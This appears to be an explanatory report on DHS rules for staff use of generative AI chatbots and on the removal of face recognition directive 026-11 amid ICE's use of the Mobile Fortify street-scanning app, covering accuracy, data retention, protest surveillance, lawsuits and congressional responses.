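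The asylum officer could no longer use ChatGPT, even for the public report, but if she had access to DHSChat, she could give it both the report and the case file. Staff lost a useful option for public documents, where the privacy risk was small, but with a single approved tool they also had fewer chances to misjudge what was public.

DHS still allowed some exceptions after the ban. Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a DHS component, used ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. A CISA spokeswoman told MeriTalk that he had permission and that the use was "short-term and limited". The agency said he last used it in mid-July, under a temporary exception granted to some employees, but Politico reported that ChatGPT use had triggered warnings after that. As of early 2026, CISA blocked ChatGPT by default unless an exception had been granted.

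### Tools and rules in late 2026

Less public information is available about staff chatbots for the period after mid-2025. DHSChat is the main replacement DHS has announced. OMB's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, requires every agency to write a policy on acceptable uses of generative AI, so DHS still needed one after the 2023 policy was withdrawn.

The department has also restricted a commercial tool well beyond its own staff. In October 2026 it banned the Chinese model DeepSeek from all federal civilian agencies and ordered its immediate removal, according to *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026). The order cited the transfer of data to servers in China and the potential for malware. The concern about data transfer is a more serious version of the one behind the 2023 public-information limit.

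DHS's general AI directive, 139-08, also applies to generative tools. Under its sole-basis rule, an asylum officer could not deny a claim solely because a chatbot's summary made it look weak, but she could cite the summary along with her own impression of the interview.

The revision that took effect in September 2026 weakened one privacy duty. According to Wilkinson, the chief privacy officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, but now has to ensure only that AI complies with them. A chatbot that let thousands of employees search one another's files, for example, might comply with every existing rule and still leave people with less privacy.

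The revised directive also calls for components to share AI models and code. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the preference for open-source software because it could increase transparency. But he warned that one component could adopt a model that another had built and reviewed for a different mission. A translation tool designed for benefit applications, for example, would raise new questions if ICE used it on the messages of people it wanted to deport.

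Bowman also objected that the chief AI officer need not tell Congress or the public about waivers. But M-25-21 requires an agency that waives one of its safeguards for high-impact AI to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary, as GAO explains. If DHS waived its sole-basis rule for a chatbot, the public might therefore never find out unless the waiver also covered one of OMB's safeguards.

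ICE is building a platform called STELLA, which will give its developers access to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. ICE says the platform will include guardrails and keep logs. *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that ICE expected a first release in the summer of 2026, but the July inventory still listed the project as not yet deployed. In response to a public records request, ICE did not provide error rates, the names of the companies involved or the types of ICE data used to train the system, saying it was still choosing the models and writing the documentation. In 2023, by contrast, DHS named the outside chatbots it approved and published a privacy assessment within a month of the policy, although it allowed staff to use the chatbots only with public information.

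## The face recognition directive's removal and the Mobile Fortify app

Directive 026-11 was still on DHS's website on 14 February 2025 but disappeared shortly afterwards, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. DHS had published its first test results under the directive a month earlier. The department's page about the directive is now labelled "archived content", which leaves it unclear whether the rules still apply.

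Two changes in March weakened the review of new systems. On 3 March CBP took over its own privacy determinations, the decisions on whether a new system needs a fuller privacy study. Later that month DHS sent layoff notices to the staff of CRCL, one of the four headquarters offices that the directive required to review each new use of face recognition.

In May DHS approved Mobile Fortify, a phone app that agents use to scan people's faces in the street. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's chronology of the app, WIRED reviewed records of the approval and reported in February 2026 that it came after DHS had dismantled centralized privacy reviews and removed department-wide limits on face recognition.

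This order of events does not prove that DHS removed the directive to make way for the app. The chronology dates the app's privacy paperwork to 1 February 2025, when the directive was still online. If that date is right, officials were preparing for street scans before the directive disappeared, which would hint at a connection. But the date fits poorly with an approval in May and may be a mistake.

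The public learned of Mobile Fortify on 26 June 2025, when the news site 404 Media reported on a leaked email to ICE's deportation branch. The email instructed officers to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know".

### Was the directive still in force?

DHS described the removal as routine website maintenance. A spokesperson quoted in Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* said such removals "do not represent a change in policy". If that is true, the directive still bound ICE and CBP when their agents began using the app. But DHS avoided saying so directly when an oversight body asked.

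That body was the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews how federal counterterrorism programs affect privacy. In a May 2025 report on TSA's face recognition, its staff wrote that DHS "did not clarify whether DHS Directive 026-11 still applies" or whether it planned an updated policy on the same issues. The staff recommended that DHS either state that the directive was controlling policy or promptly adopt a similar one.

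The staff also found that the Chief Privacy Officer had not carried out the privacy compliance review the directive required for TSA's program. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, said TSA had given no schedule for such reviews and had not committed to sharing the results with oversight bodies. The directive's removal cannot explain this lapse, because the review had still not taken place by February 2025, when the directive had been publicly in force for 17 months, mostly under the administration that wrote it.

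The report had less authority than a decision by the full board. President Trump had fired the board's three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams, and no quorum. Staff therefore prepared the report in their own name, and Williams released it, as Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform* explains. It was unclear whether TSA or DHS leaders accepted the findings.

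Jeramie Scott, senior counsel at EPIC, said in autumn 2025 that it was "very unclear what the policy is", or whether DHS had one. EPIC still cited the directive that November, in a coalition letter asking the department's Chief Privacy Officer to stop the street scans. This was a reasonable tactic because, if DHS maintains that its policy has not changed, critics can hold it to the published text.

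On 5 September 2025, ICE also awarded the face recognition company Clearview AI a new contract with a reported total value of $9.2 million, of which it committed $3.75 million at the start. The same directive would cover Clearview's software, so the uncertainty extends beyond Mobile Fortify.

Even if Directive 026-11 had lapsed, ICE agents remained under a limit similar to its sole-basis rule, because the general AI directive of January 2025 has its own version. The chief AI officer can now waive that limit, however.

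### How the app works

An agent photographs someone with a phone, and the app sends the photo to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which CBP normally uses to check travelers at ports of entry. If that finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints, and the app compares them with IDENT, the government's largest biometric database. When there is a match, the agent sees biographical information and whether the person has a deportation order.

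Reports differ on how many images the app draws on. 404 Media put the number at 200 million in *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, and found that ICE might later add commercial databases. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion for all the images in the databases behind the app, though the app may not compare every photo with all of those images.

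Searching more photos creates more chances of a false match. At an error rate of one in a million comparisons, a search of 200 million photos would return about 200 wrong candidates on average, and a search of 1.2 billion would return about 1,200, unless DHS set a stricter threshold for a match.

A good result in DHS's tests of CBP's airport systems does not show that phone scans in the street are accurate, because most errors in DHS's tests came from the cameras. Travelers at an airport usually hold still and face a fixed camera, while an agent in the street may be photographing a frightened or unwilling person in poor light.

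DHS keeps the photos and fingerprints from ICE agents' Mobile Fortify scans for 15 years, even when the person is a US citizen or the photo matches nothing in its records. At airports, by contrast, it deletes citizens' photos within 12 hours.

Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*. By early June, Matthew Elliston, an ICE assistant director, had told a border security conference that the total exceeded 200,000, according to several attendees who spoke to 404 Media. If both figures are roughly right, agents used the app about as often in the first five months of 2026 as in all the time before.

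### The sole-basis rule

The directive's ban on using a match as the sole basis for enforcement is hard to reconcile with ICE's description of the app. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had called a match a "definitive determination" of a person's status that outweighed even a birth certificate. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025) objects more cautiously that agents "apparently have the discretion" to treat a match this way.

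Suppose agents stop a woman who shows them a US birth certificate, and the app returns the name of a noncitizen with a deportation order. If they arrest her, they are relying on the match over the only other evidence of her identity. Finding her at a workplace they were raiding would not show that she is the woman in the database, though DHS could cite it as other grounds for the arrest. The directive does not specify how much extra evidence is enough, so DHS has some room to argue, but it would have to point to something besides the match.

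A case in Oregon shows why the rule is needed. A CBP official testified that agents had scanned a detained woman during an immigration raid and that the app returned two different names. Both were incorrect, according to 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. Because the names differed, an agent could tell that at least one was wrong without knowing her real name. The case shows that a match is not definitive, though one case cannot show how often the app makes mistakes.

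Part of the confusion comes from the word "verify". In its privacy paperwork for a similar app for local police, DHS wrote that officers would use it to "verify" a target's identity. If an agent had a warrant for a particular man, comparing the person in front of him with that man's photo would be verification as the directive defines it. Searching hundreds of millions of records is identification, which is riskier. WIRED reported in its February 2026 article that Mobile Fortify cannot verify who people are.

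### Surveillance and protest

It is harder to say whether the app breaks the directive's ban on indiscriminate or wide-scale surveillance and tracking. DHS's best argument is that each scan identifies one person in one encounter, as its airport cameras do, and that the app's 200,000 uses are few compared with the number of travelers those cameras process.

But people expect officers to check their identity at a border post, not on a sidewalk. The app's paperwork allows agents to photograph both "an individual or associates of that individual", so someone could end up in the database merely for standing next to a target. Keeping unmatched photos for 15 years also goes beyond identifying a person during a stop. Whether the scans are "indiscriminate" depends largely on whether agents need a reason to suspect someone before taking the photo, which is not clear from the paperwork.

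The use of face recognition on protesters is a more direct conflict. NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin acknowledged this use at a congressional hearing in June 2026. He said the department had identified people at protests outside a detention center in Newark, New Jersey, who had also been at protests in Oregon. Recognizing the same people at protests in both states is tracking in the ordinary sense of the word.

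DHS might reply that it was investigating crimes at both places. According to early accounts, the directive barred targeting people "solely" for exercising their rights, which would strengthen that defense. The defense would be weaker for people whom agents had no reason to suspect of anything. NPR does not report which software DHS used on the protesters Mullin described, but Bloomberg found that agents had used Mobile Fortify while detaining American protesters.

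People who watch immigration arrests in Minnesota and Maine have described similar treatment. They said agents photographed their faces and license plates and often knew their names and where they lived. Some agents told observers that their photos would go into a database of "domestic terrorists". The administration has repeatedly denied that a database of protesters exists. Cooper Quintin, a technologist at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, thinks the dispute is over what the database is called: "Maybe they don't call it that." This is plausible because the app stores every photo, but a general collection of photos is different from a list of people labeled as protesters.

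### Opting out, approval and testing

The app does not clearly break the opt-out rule, even though DHS wrote in the privacy paperwork that ICE "does not provide the opportunity for individuals to decline or consent". The directive gave citizens a right to opt out only of uses outside law enforcement, and DHS can argue that finding people to deport is law enforcement.

The result is still harsh for citizens, because agents usually do not know who is a citizen when they take the photo. 404 Media's *ICE and CBP Agents Are Scanning Peoples' Faces on the Street* describes a video in which Border Patrol agents stop two young men on bikes, apparently in Chicago, and ask one of them for ID. The one filming says he was born in the United States. A right that depended on citizenship would help him little if the agents wanted to scan his face to find out whether he was a citizen.

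Whether the app's approval met the directive's requirements is more doubtful, because DHS approved the app after the changes of March 2025. If the directive applied, DHS would need to show that all four headquarters offices, including CRCL, had still reviewed the app beforehand. The privacy document that 404 Media obtained does not settle this, because it is only a first screening to decide whether a system needs closer study.

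Because bias tests are due only every three years, DHS could argue that it has until May 2028 to test Mobile Fortify. The delay would matter most for the people whom agents scan most often. EPIC's coalition wrote that agents were mainly using face recognition on people of color, which it said "virtually guarantees" misidentifications. Misidentifications do seem guaranteed in any system used 200,000 times, but only a test could show how unevenly they affect different groups.

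### DHS's defense and the courts

DHS has given few details about the app. In October 2025 it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods". It later told the Washington Post that the app was subject to "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" on data access, use and retention. In June 2026 it told NPR that its methods were constitutional and that ICE respected "civil liberties and privacy interests".

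Even if a court found that the Constitution allows agents to photograph faces in public, agents could still violate the department's own directive by arresting someone based only on a match. The claim of strict limits is easier to assess, because a fifteen-year limit on keeping a photo of a citizen who matched nothing is loose.

People wrongly identified by the app would probably struggle to sue under the directive, because internal policies generally do not create rights that individuals can enforce. The Supreme Court held in *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), a deportation case, that an agency must follow its own regulations, but courts have applied that rule less consistently to internal policies. A plaintiff would also have to show that the directive was still in force, and DHS would not tell the oversight board's staff whether it was. Claims under the Constitution or federal statutes have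 a stronger legal basis.

In their January 2026 lawsuit, Illinois and Chicago cited the directive mainly as background, as one of the internal safeguards that DHS had rolled back, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*. Their main objection was that DHS was building a biometric registry of people inside the country without warrants, consent or suspicion of each person. They also alleged that agents had scanned teenagers near schools. These are allegations, but the 15-year retention period comes from DHS's own paperwork.

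A newer case concerns people who observed ICE in Maine. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) reports that court records show how ICE's data on a person can reach CBP's border screening. Palantir, a data analysis company, supplies ICE's case management software. An observer whose details entered ICE's records at a protest might therefore face extra questions when returning from a vacation abroad months later.

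### Congress and the app for local police

Nine Democratic senators urged ICE to stop using Mobile Fortify in September 2025, warning that it could misidentify people of color and threaten free speech. Six Democratic lawmakers later proposed a bill to restrict the app and ban a version for local police. A separate bill, the Traveler Privacy Protection Act, would keep TSA's face recognition at airport checkpoints voluntary but would not cover street scans. *Understanding ICE Surveillance* (2026), from the University of Michigan's Ford School, reports that these efforts had made little progress by June 2026.

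DHS was by then planning to extend the technology to local police. In June 2026 404 Media published the privacy paperwork for the ICE Task Force Module, an app for local officers who carry out immigration enforcement under agreements with ICE. Its article *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* counted 1,220 agencies in the program, in 32 states and two territories. NPR reported around 1,300 agencies in the branch of the program that lets officers make immigration arrests during routine police work.

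Like Mobile Fortify, the local app searches more than 250 million DHS and State Department records and keeps photos for 15 years. But it shows officers much less. They see either an instruction not to detain the person or a reference code they can use to ask ICE for more information. This limits how much personal data reaches local police and gives ICE a chance to catch a mistake before an arrest, although that check does not help if ICE also treats the match as definitive.

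It is unclear how many officers have the app. The paperwork gives a launch date of 24 September 2025, which NPR took as a sign that police were already using it. 404 Media was less sure. It had reported in November 2025 on what appears to be the same app under the name Mobile Identify, which disappeared from Google's app store soon afterwards.

Directive 026-11 covered systems operated on DHS's behalf, so if it is still in force, it should apply to local officers who use an ICE app to enforce immigration law. They would then need more than a match to arrest someone. Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project asked whether officers would need a reason to stop a person before scanning them, or could "walk around taking photos of whoever". The available paperwork also does not specify how officers would be trained or how someone could challenge a wrong match.
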